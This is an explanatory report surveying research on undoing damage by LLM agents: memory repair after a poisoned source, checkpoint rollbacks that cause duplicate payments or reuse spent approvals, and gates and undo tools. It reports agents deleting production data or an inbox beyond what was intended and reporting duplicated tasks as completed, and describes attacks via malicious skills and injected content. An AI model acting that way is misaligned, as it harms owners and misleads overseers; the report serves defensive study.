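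Uyar compared the methods on eight series of tasks, using a program with fixed rules in place of a language model. All the recovery methods stopped the attack, but deleting the bad source, clearing the memory, or withdrawing the descendants without rerunning anything also lost all the useful information that later questions depended on. Selective repair kept 75% of that information, as did returning to a checkpoint and rerunning everything since. After the attack was found, selective repair took 9 model calls and the checkpoint method took 17. An agent with no repair made 8 calls over the same period, so selective repair added about one call and the checkpoint method about nine.

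This saving appeared only when the agent stored separate notes. When the agent kept a single rolling summary, the software could not safely isolate the affected steps, so it returned to the checkpoint every time. A smaller test with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, used separate notes and two of the task series. The attack persisted in all six runs without repair and in none of the six runs with repair.

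| | Whole-memory rollback (ChronoMem) | Selective repair (Uyar) |
|---|---|---|
| What it restores | The entire memory as it was at one version | The current memory, without the effects of the bad source |
| Good work it loses | Everything stored after that version | Whatever it can't rebuild from clean inputs |
| What the operator must know | A version from before the damage | The bad source, and a complete record of what came from it |
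| Past payments and messages | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Rollback is better when the firm knows roughly when the trouble began but not what caused it. Selective repair suits a firm that has traced the source and has months of good notes to protect. In Uyar's tests the bad source was already known, but finding it may well be the hardest part of a real case.

### How rare recovery tools are

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, 27 of which include rollback. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after memory has gone bad, or what resources it takes. The 27 include works that restore stored memories, undo part of a multi-step task, or reverse effects in the outside world, so the count overstates how many could help reverse a payment that has already settled.

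The survey included a specific search for work on rollback and deletion, so the low number is probably not due to an oversight. But it covers research papers, not products, and some products do offer recovery. Anthropic's hosted service keeps old versions of memories, and Su and colleagues note that Google's Vertex AI can return a single memory to an earlier revision. Rollback is also becoming more common in research, appearing in none of the surveyed works from before 2025 but in 9.5% of those from 2026.

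Ding and colleagues propose testing these abilities with the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which feeds an agent's memory system a series of events. In one series, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same message twice, a colleague proposes a different value, and the owner asks the system to delete the detail. An ordinary memory test would check only the final answer, but this protocol also fails a system if the deleted value survives in a summary or if someone without current permission changed it.

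The protocol separately scores the duties a system must carry out, such as recording a deletion or reporting a conflict, and checks that nothing has leaked. A single combined score would be misleading because, in a pilot with nine series of events, a system that stored nothing passed all 41 leak checks but met none of the 15 duties. Three systems that kept the raw text each met 7 duties. Two that extracted facts from the text met 4 and 3, and the weaker of them, a local installation of mem0, also leaked a deleted billing address.

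A reference program that follows the protocol's own rules met all 15 duties, which shows only that a system can meet them. The other systems had no fields for information such as the current state of a permission or an unresolved conflict. Ding and colleagues have not tested whether adding those fields would be enough. The pilot also used small models, and it checks whether a system records a rollback, not whether the recovery works.

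### Is text easier to clean than weights?

A single fact in a text file that its owner reads is clearly much easier to inspect and delete than one stored in a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues tried to remove outdated material from an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on records of tool use. Their method raised suppression of the material from 9 to about 86 on a scale from 0 to 100. Retraining the adapter on valid data reached 92 but took 8.4 times as much computing.

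In the same experiment, after the researchers had repaired the adapter but not the stored text, 83% of the agent's later actions still used invalid information, because summaries and other derived items remained available. Searching a memory for "4471" finds exact copies of the account number but misses a line such as "use Halden's new account". Text is easy to delete once somebody has found it, but when a model keeps rewriting the text, finding all of it depends on the dependency graph.

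### What erasure law requires

The law requires some deletions. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right in certain cases to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws the consent the organisation relied on and it has no other legal ground for keeping the data. Exceptions include records that the law requires an organisation to keep and data needed in legal claims. The regulation doesn't cover purely personal or household use.

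Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a summary about a customer can be personal data, just like the conversation it came from. Article 19 requires an organisation to tell the recipients of personal data when it erases that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Those recipients can include another company whose agent holds a copy. Halden Paper has no right to erasure because it is a company, but an employee named in its emails does.

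This duty can conflict with keeping the journal. Ding and colleagues point out that if a ledger's rule is never to remove anything, complying with an erasure request breaks that rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete records, and suggests blanking out particular fields, keeping records for less time, or not collecting some of them. Alternatively, the journal could hold only references to personal details that the organisation stores elsewhere and can delete. After a deletion, an investigator could still see that the agent had read a certain item on a certain day, but not what the item contained.

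## Why restoring a checkpoint does not undo a run

Repairing an agent's memory changes what it does in later runs, but when a run fails halfway, its operator usually wants to go back a few steps and try again. Many agent products offer this through checkpoints, which are saved copies of some of an agent's state. A rollback returns that state to an earlier checkpoint.

No checkpoint covers everything a run may have changed. The recovery boundary separates the state that a rollback restores from the state it leaves unchanged. A payment to another company lies outside that boundary, so an agent that resumes from a checkpoint saved before the payment may pay again.

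### What each kind of checkpoint saves

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that checkpoint agents and tested five of them. LangGraph and CrewAI save the state of the framework, the software that runs the model in a loop. Hermes and Cline save the files the agent is working on. E2B saves a whole sandbox (an isolated computer in the cloud), including the memory of running programs.

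| System | When it saves | What a rollback restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After each step of a workflow | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Project files and running programs |
| CrewAI | After each completed task, by default | Task progress, outputs and the agents' working memory | Project files and running programs |
| Hermes | Before changing a file or running a command it recognises as destructive | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | The rest of the conversation, running programs and files over 10 MB |
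| Cline | After file changes and terminal commands | Project files, the task history or both, as the user chooses | Running programs and files outside the project |
| E2B | When the developer's code requests it | The sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | Agent records kept outside the sandbox |

None of the five restores outside services. A checkpoint that covers more also takes more time and storage, and users don't always want one. Someone using Cline may want to restore the old files but keep the discussion of what went wrong, which Cline allows. The agent's task history then describes files it no longer has.

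### What the agent resumes with

In slightly simplified notation, Wu and colleagues write an agent's situation after a rollback as

*X* = (*s*_K ⊕ ρ, *W*_now)

Here *K* is the set of components the checkpoint covers, and *s*_K is their saved state. The state of the agent's other components is ρ. Each of these may keep its newer state, or may have restarted from an older one after a crash. The symbol ⊕ means that the software combines *s*_K and ρ. *W*_now is the outside world at the time of the rollback, which the rollback doesn't change even if *K* includes every component of the agent.

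Suppose the bookkeeping assistant pays a genuine invoice, notes the payment in its memory file, and then crashes. The framework restores a checkpoint from just before the payment, when the invoice was approved but unpaid. The memory file is outside the checkpoint, so it still records the payment, and the bank has already sent the money. Each record was accurate when it was made, but the task list never showed the invoice as unpaid while the bank showed a payment during the original run. The firm may pay twice if the agent doesn't read its memory file first.

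Restoring a checkpoint does not guarantee what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity. Execution continuity means that anything the agent carries across a rollback, such as an approval or a test result, is consistent with a run that was never interrupted.

### Five ways for the parts to disagree

The study sorts these failures into five types. The simplest is incomplete coverage, where the checkpoint omits something the agent needs. For example, an agent validates a deployment file, and the framework saves a record that it passed. After a crash, the software rebuilds the workspace from its original template. The agent then deploys an unvalidated file because its saved state still records a pass.

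An inconsistent checkpoint has all its parts, but they come from different moments. For example, an agent might fix a security flaw and then run tests, which pass. If a rollback restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the fix, the agent may submit the flawed version without testing it again.

External mismatch occurs when the world has changed since the checkpoint. For example, an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents, and one of them later leaves the company. A rollback brings back the old list, and the agent sends the next document to the former employee.

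A restored agent may also act differently the second time, because language models and many tools are partly random. Suppose an agent runs a random set of tests before releasing software. One test finds a defect, but the run crashes before the framework saves the result. After the rollback, the agent selects a different set of tests, they all pass, and it releases the defective software.

The last type is the unrecorded external effect. For example, an agent asks a cloud service for a new credential, but the run fails before the agent can record the credential's identifier. After the rollback, the agent asks for another credential and manages only that one. The first credential stays active, and nobody tracks it.

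Wu and colleagues produced three such mismatches in real frameworks. In Hermes, a clean security scan was attached to an earlier, malicious version of the project. In Cline, the restored task referred to a disposable test mailbox, but the mail service had a real one selected, so the agent set up forwarding on the real mailbox. In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments. Nobody altered a checkpoint in any of these cases, and the rollback commands worked as documented.

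### How often the failures appeared in tests

To measure how common the failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two public benchmarks, TerminalBench and AgentBench, in all five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they used the system's own command to roll back to a randomly chosen checkpoint, then looked for the five failures. The table shows the percentage of executions with each failure.

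| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Differing replay | Unrecorded external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B had no failures in the first two columns because it copies the sandbox's files and memory together. Copying both helped much less with replay, which still differed in half of its executions.

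The study counted a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. That covers much of what an agent handles, so these figures don't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks do harm. The researchers built attacks from 30 of the failures they found, and all 30 worked, but in each case they assumed that the agent was already using a malicious skill.

The 2.3% figure is low mainly because most of the benchmark tasks involve local files, databases or simulated surroundings, and so give the agent no payment or message to lose track of. Wu and colleagues also built 96 workflows that each included a payment, a message or a change to an outside resource, and made each one fail after the action but before the checkpoint that would have recorded it. After recovery, 90 of the 96 went wrong. When the software instead recorded the action before taking it,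 93 went wrong, since an agent may then skip a payment it never made.

The rate in real work depends on how often agents act on outside services and how often they fail in the short gap before the action is recorded. Neither test measured these frequencies, so neither 2.3% nor 94% is a rate for real work.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs from AppWorld, the simulation of phone and computer apps, in which an agent's code failed naturally after some of its changes had taken effect. After seeing the error, the agents rewrote the code and carried on without returning to a checkpoint. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run, from which the researchers estimate a rate of 24.6% for the whole collection. In 20 of the 30, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the others, it deleted user data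 or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app, and most involved older or small models, so the estimate may not apply to current products. The cases do show that these errors can occur without an attacker or an artificial crash.

### How a $500 transfer becomes $1,000

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. Then a service that confirms receipts returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference number.

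| Moment | Agent's context | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Transfer to Bob is pending | Nothing sent |
| First transfer | Sent, reference A | $500, reference A |
| Crash and rollback | Transfer to Bob is pending | $500, reference A |
| Second transfer | Sent, reference B | $500, reference A; $500, reference B |

Bob now has $1,000. Each transfer looks normal in the bank's records, so an auditor would have to compare the transfers with the user's request to spot the error.

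The researchers tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one, which shows that restoring caused the duplicates. Because the checkpoint always came just before the irreversible action, the experiment doesn't show how often a real crash would come at a moment that leads to a duplicate.

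A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. In another test, the agent received a single-use token as permission to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a rollback returned the agent's context to a point between the approval and the deletion, so the agent again held the token but had no record of using it. A server that checked only the token's signature accepted it for a different customer's data in both trials. A server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that measures how well systems roll back a tool's effects once the authority for them has lapsed.

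Zheng, Yang and colleagues collected reports from users of 12 agent frameworks, including reports of duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n, an automation tool. They found no framework that ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding a session cannot undo effects outside that session.

### Why request identifiers can fail

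Payment services have a standard protection against repeated requests. The program attaches a unique identifier, often called an idempotency key, to the request. The server carries out only the first request with a given key and returns the stored result for any repeat. A carefully written program saves the key before sending the request, or always calculates it the same way, so that a retry carries the same key.

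An agent's model writes the request afresh each time. If the checkpoint dates from before the model made up the reference number, the restored context doesn't contain it, and the model makes up another. Turning off random word sampling doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in graphics chips can still change the output. The bank's duplicate check then misses the repeated request, even though the check is working properly, because the two reference numbers differ.

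Identifiers work well when the agent still has them. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks where a request timed out or otherwise went wrong. When every service accepted identifiers, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reused the original identifier in 432 retries of delayed requests, and none produced a duplicate. In two other retries the agent made up a new identifier, and both produced duplicates.

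Checking before retrying doesn't reliably prevent duplicates. The strongest models almost never repeated an action that had already finished, because they checked first. But when the original request was still on its way, they found nothing and tried again, and 56% of these episodes ended in a duplicate. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an operator can't rely on the agent to notice the duplicate.

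Li's agents retried within one session and could still see the identifiers they had used. A rollback removes those identifiers from the context, so they have to be stored somewhere the rollback doesn't affect.

### Records that survive a rollback

The surrounding software can create the identifier. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested software that gives each action a fixed identifier and records the action in a permanent ledger before sending it. After a crash, the software checks with the target service whether the action took place. In 200 tests that combined a crash with a repeated request, this design produced no repeated effects, while each of three simpler designs produced 117.

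When the software did not ask the service whether an action had happened, it still made no duplicates, but in all 100 relevant crashes it could not tell whether the action had gone through. A firm would then not know whether it still owed the money. The full design ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one, and it needs a target service that honours identifiers and lets the software check past actions. Xu also recorded the models' requests in advance and replayed them unchanged, so the tests do not cover the difficulty in Bob's case, which is recognising that a newly written request repeats an old one.

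Software could recognise a repeated request by its content. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates an identifier from the agent's name, the type of action, the details of the request and a rounded time. This assumes that the model fills in the details the same way each time and that the retry falls within the same time interval. It also assumes that nobody wants to do the same thing twice in quick succession.

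Trofimov and Novikov's data suggest that the last assumption often fails. They calculated that software blocking any call with the same content as an earlier successful one would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 runs it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had just emptied. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, the model was left to choose the identifiers. It gave repeated actions new ones, and harm did not detectably fall.

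Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose having a second language model make the comparison. Their design, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a rollback, the second model compares each new call with the log and ignores details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times. If the agent again tries to send $500 to Bob, ACRFence returns the original result without contacting the bank. If the agent tries to send the money to someone else, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the run, called a fork. ACRFence also warns an agent that is about to reuse a spent approval.

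The researchers had not yet built ACRFence when they described it, so nobody knows how often the second model would be wrong. If a user really does owe Bob another $500, the second payment might never be sent. The design also assumes that every irreversible call passes through the log, which would be false if an agent found another way to reach the bank.

The list of used tokens on the server is a simpler remedy for approvals because it requires no judgement about what the agent meant. It works only if the list isn't rolled back too. The researchers cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which restoring the server's database brought back a single-use token.

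Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that software check a rollback before it takes effect. In their example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop. The agent authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to an earlier checkpoint to look at another. A permanent record still shows the approval and the payment. The software can therefore treat a repeated request for approval as a use of the existing approval, and refuse any plan that pays both suppliers. Their algorithm either finds every safe way to continue or proves there is none, and they checked the algorithm's core with the proof assistant Lean.

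For the guarantee to hold, the record must include every call and approval and show which calls refer to the same purchase. The software also needs a list of the possible calls and their permitted orders in advance, and every call has to pass through it. A purchasing procedure can meet these conditions, but they would be much harder to meet for a general office assistant, because nobody knows beforehand which tools it will use.

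### Restoring the context and the files together

A rollback can be much more complete when the work stays inside a project folder. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and files together each time the model makes a decision. An agent that is stuck can return both to an earlier checkpoint and keep a short summary of what it tried.

They tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and then removed one part at a time.

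| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without any rollback | 62.2% |
| Restore context and files, and keep a summary | 87.8% |
| Restore context only, and keep a summary | 43.9% |
| Restore files only, and keep a summary | 65.9% |
| Restore context and files, with no summary | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than having no rollback. The agent went back to an earlier conversation but worked on files that its abandoned attempt had already changed, the kind of mismatch Wu and colleagues describe. The summary also mattered because it gave the agent a reason not to repeat a faulty plan. In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, the fault was often in a plan that a restored agent would probably have followed again.

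In one task, an agent had repaired a software library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately damaged test files that it was supposed to preserve. Restarting the task recovered the files but lost the repairs. The full AgentRewind system went back to the moment before the mistake, so the agent kept its repairs, got the original files back and finished the task.

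After each failed submission in the tests, a hidden checker described the first requirement that the work didn't meet. This feedback, which many real jobs lack, helped the agent see that it was stuck. Zhuang and colleagues also limit recovery to the project folder and say that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It doesn't rerun the steps before the checkpoint, but the agent may repeat a payment made after the checkpoint unless the summary mentions that payment.

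### A contract for resuming

Resumed runs can repeat actions even without randomness in the model. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks, mostly with ordinary Python code in place of a model so that every run made the same decisions, and completed work still ran again. When Khan killed a LangGraph process after it had saved a task's result, the resumed run repeated the task, even though, according to its documentation, LangGraph doesn't rerun successful steps.

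CrewAI also repeated a completed step after restoring a checkpoint. It had rebuilt its own state from the beginning, so its counter showed the correct final value even though the step had taken effect twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice. Khan caught the error only by keeping a separate log of outside effects.

Khan proposes a contract of six rules that resuming software should meet:

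- A resumed run continues from the last point on record.
- No completed effect happens again within the same branch of a run.
- If a person returns to a decision and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
- The software refuses to save an invalid checkpoint.
- One approval permits one use.
- The same saved record always leads to the same choice of which steps to skip and which to run.

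LangGraph broke the third rule in all 80 runs with real Claude models, because it applied the person's first answer even after they had gone back and changed it. The fifth rule held when answers arrived one after another but failed when several processes delivered the same approval at once. With 16 processes, the approved action happened 16 times in each of ten repetitions. An approval stayed usable while the approved step was running, so a slower step left more time for duplicates.

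The third and fifth rules can also conflict. A second "yes" for the same decision may be an accidental duplicate, which the software should ignore, or a request for a new branch, which it should carry out. Khan proves that no software can always get this right unless the message indicates which is meant.

To "machine-check" the contract, Khan wrote a small reference design in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely, and used a program to confirm that the design obeyed all six rules in each of its 7.4 million possible states. A separate proof extends this result to designs of any size. The check does not show whether a particular framework follows the reference design, so Khan tested the frameworks separately.

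Khan also built REMIT, a repair for LangGraph. Its optional gate claims an approval in a shared database before any step runs, then lets one process proceed and refuses the others. This worked in all ten repetitions, including when the processes ran on two separate machines, but it requires every process to use the same database. Khan leaves the gate off by default because LangGraph reads saved state the same way whether it is inspecting a run or resuming one, so just looking at a waiting run could use up the approval.

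Another option is to replace the framework's checkpoints with software designed to survive crashes. DBOS, an engine of this kind, passed every test Khan gave it but took about three to five times as long to act on an approval.

Duplicates could still occur even with full compliance with the contract. The second rule applies only within a branch, so a user who deliberately starts a new branch from before a payment may pay again. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, Khan relies on an idempotency key at the payment service. Bob's agent crashed after the bank had sent the money but before the framework had saved any record of it, so the bank would still need a way to recognise the second request as a repeat.

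## Limits on what an agent can change

Restoring a checkpoint or repairing an agent's memory cannot reverse a settled payment, so operators also need limits that apply before the agent acts. Some limits remove an ability from the agent, so they work whatever the model decides. Others leave the ability in place and rely on a person or program to catch a bad action in time.

### Controls to set before a run

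The controls below run roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. If the bookkeeping assistant had been able to prepare payments but not send them, it could not have paid the forged Halden Paper account by itself. But somebody at the firm would then have to send every payment.

A less drastic option is to give the agent a short list of permitted actions. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing cloud services, limits its planning agent to seven kinds of action. A small program checks each proposed repair before it runs. If the program rejects a repair, it returns the rule that the repair broke. The agent gets up to three attempts. Safety doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, because the agent can't express any other kind of action.

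*ANI-Gamut* (2026) offers some evidence that boundaries built into a system matter more than how an agent issues commands. In this pilot, agents configured a computer network shared by several customers. Better interfaces helped the agents finish more tasks but did not change how often they damaged other customers' networks. The network itself kept the customers apart, so mistakes could not spread between them. The pilot had only four runs per interface with faults present, so it illustrates the idea more than it proves it.

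Many agents need some access, but the operator can limit what each credential permits and how long it lasts. PocketOS lacked this control. A token that could only add and remove web domains could not have deleted a storage volume, and one that expired after an hour might have stopped working before the agent found it. Narrow credentials don't help when the agent's job requires the same permission as the harmful action. The bookkeeping assistant needs permission to pay suppliers, which also lets it pay the wrong one.

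Letting an agent work on a copy of files or code protects the original from its mistakes, provided that the agent can't reach the original. Under that condition, a copy would have reduced the reported loss of 48,218 files to a nuisance. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment but still deleted the production database. Copying is also not always practical. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators often can't duplicate a running cluster or a production database and merge the results back later.

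With soft deletion, the system hides an item and erases it only after a waiting period. Railway's 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS cancel the deletion if it had covered API requests. It would also have helped the Railway customer who deleted a volume by mistake without using an agent. The waiting period offers no protection if the agent's credentials also allow it to erase hidden items before the period ends.

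Backups help when the live copy is gone, but only if the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite them. With a separate, tested backup, the Swedish television producers would not have had to make a second edit, regardless of who or what deleted the first one. Database engineers describe a backup plan by how much recent work it may lose and how long recovery may take. PocketOS's own backups did badly on both measures. Ding and colleagues find that research on agent memory has not adopted these measures.

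Recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how a user asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it tried to move was lost. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly argues that the mistaken assumption behind such damage also undermines the agent's attempt to repair it, and recommends read-only backups, versioned data and a log written before each operation, all of which a person can use without the agent.

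An approval gate on the deletion tool would have stopped Summer Yue's agent from emptying her inbox. A similar gate on payments might not have stopped the Halden payment, because the payment would have looked plausible to whoever had to approve it.

Stop conditions are the weakest control because they act only after something has happened, but they limit the damage from repeated actions. If an agent needed fresh permission after 100 deletions, the run that reportedly removed those 48,218 files would have paused within its first second. A turn limit would have ended the run in which an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner" and waited for a reply, but only after the renaming. Neither limit would have helped PocketOS, where a single request caused all the damage.

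### Tools that carry their own undo

Deleting a database also deletes the information needed to rebuild it, so software has to prepare the undo beforehand. In CoAgent, which coordinates several agents working on the same system, every tool that changes something has three parts. The table shows these parts for a command that deletes a database called "foo".

| Part | When it runs | What it does |
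|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Immediately before the action | Saves the structure of "foo" and all its rows in a temporary folder |
| Execute | When the agent's call goes ahead | Deletes "foo" |
| Reverse | Whenever the software needs to undo the action | Rebuilds "foo" from the saved copy |

CoAgent uses the third part to keep agents from interfering with each other. It ranks the agents when they start and is designed to produce the same result as if they had worked one at a time in that order. If a change arrives out of order, CoAgent reverses the changes that should have come after it, applies it, and then reapplies the others.

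CoAgent's undo is designed to resolve conflicts between agents, which limits how well it protects an owner from an agent's mistakes. The software empties its temporary folder once the agent's session is accepted, so an owner who later discovers that the agent deleted the wrong database will find no copy there. An operator who also wants to correct mistakes would have to keep the copies for longer. Saving a large database also takes time and disk space, and the copy won't include rows that a program outside CoAgent's control adds after the copy is made but before the deletion.

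Some actions, such as sending an outside email or making a payment, cannot be reversed. The developer marks the tools for these actions as unrecoverable, and CoAgent blocks them until every agent with an earlier rank has finished, so that no earlier agent can still change the information a payment depends on. No person reviews the payment during this wait, and if only one agent is running, the payment goes out immediately.

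Lyu and colleagues tested the design on 71 cloud maintenance tasks, starting with no tools. A second agent, which could read the system but not change it, built tools as needed and ended up with 25. All 12 tools that changed something had a reverse part that could run. Agents restricted to these tools passed 63 tasks, while agents with an unrestricted command line passed 45. The restricted agents also took 20% less time and cost 14% less.

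The improvement probably had little to do with the ability to undo changes. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to the tool list, which served as a checklist. For example, a tool for listing service ports gave the agent a cue to compare them. The result is still evidence against the assumption that restricting an agent must make it less useful.

### Undoing several steps in order

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the saga, the database technique described earlier, to groups of agents. Each step *T*_i has a compensating step *C*_i that the designers define in advance. If step *T*_j fails, the software runs the compensating steps for everything that came before it, starting with the most recent:

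*C*_{j−1}, *C*_{j−2}, …, *C*_1

In one example, agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. They book a flight, then a Berlin hotel, a train and a Cologne hotel. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, and the agents plan again. The traveller may still lose cancellation fees, so these cancellations compensate for the earlier bookings rather than restore the original state.

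The experiments tested planning and involved no real bookings. In one puzzle, friends had to reach a wedding on time, and news of a traffic jam arrived at 1:00 pm. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had one of them, Pat, leave for the airport shortly after 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed steps outside the model to prevent this kind of error. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but they used four puzzles and models from early 2025, and they do not report how often compensation succeeds.

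Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, provide better measurements. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Before each repair, the software records the state of the parts it is about to change. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software compares the severity of the fault before and after:

μ = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. The repair stays unless μ has risen, in which case an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

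STRATUS allows only actions that it can undo. It rejects other destructive commands or replaces them, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The researchers used GPT-4o on 13 repair problems to test how much the undo mattered.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
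| Try another repair without undoing the last | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first cleaned up after its failed attempt. The sample is small and the model old, but the gap between nine and three is hard to dismiss. The results on a second set of 18 problems are less persuasive. STRATUS solved nine of them, but in eight problems it took advantage of a quirk of the test, in which restarting a program removed the fault, whereas a real configuration error would have come back.

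Chen and colleagues prove that the severity is never higher after a repair has finished or been undone than it was at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. The paper calls the intermediate states "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but a customer using the service would notice when the severity reached 30.

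Compensating steps can fail too, because they are tool calls like any other. The hotel's deadline for free cancellation may have passed, or its website may be down. If each of the three cancellations in the travel example had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, all three would work only about 86% of the time. In the other cases, at least one booking would remain, and a person would have to sort it out.

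*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem, in which a change takes effect but its confirmation gets lost. Agents built on two small Llama models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could normally complete. Request identifiers prevented all duplicates in the three workflows whose services honoured them, while every retry produced a duplicate in five workflows with no such protection. The benchmark lists five moments at which recovery can break down, and its experiments cover three of them. They don't cover faults during compensation, when the agent is undoing its earlier changes, so how often agents fail at that stage is still largely unmeasured.

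### Software that judges each call

A gate can also allow or block each call as the agent proposes it. POLAR, whose scoring rule is described earlier, works backwards through the proposed calls, looks up an inverse for each one and blocks the call if the resulting score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, compared with having no gate. The clearest gains were for four weaker models in the airline setting, whose scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had blocked that model 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods, which many customers may well have requested.

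Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In one test, the researchers kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline has none, so the gate blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests, so blocking changes did about as well as the search. The score measures completed tasks, so none of these results shows how much harm the gate prevented.

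Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that uses their classes R0 to R4. Under their suggested policy, an agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it notifies someone afterwards. It must ask before R2 actions unless they fit a pre-approved budget, and before every R3 action. It may never take an R4 action on its own authority. Once an agent has read any data in a session, the gate assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination.

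The researchers tested the gate on records of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. Of these, 949 contained an attack and 1,209 were ordinary work. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the harmful action in 29 of those. They then counted where each rule would have paused the agent.

| Rule | Harmful actions gated, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
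|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| R0–R4 gate with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
| Same gate, treating web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate caught 11 more harmful actions with only nine more requests, but the last row shows that the whole gain depends on how it treats web visits. Although fetching a page is a form of reading, the address the agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. A simple read/write rule with the same exception for web visits might have done as well, so the result is better evidence for watching web requests than for using the five classes.

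Even with a perfect score in 29 cases, the true rate of missed harmful actions could still be about one in ten. The runs had already happened, so the study can't show what a person would have answered or how the agent would have reacted to a refusal.

Every rule in the table leads to too many requests. The R0–R4 gate would have paused about 22% of the calls in ordinary runs. Of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving copies of private files in advance removed just one request from the ordinary runs, because few of their calls qualified.

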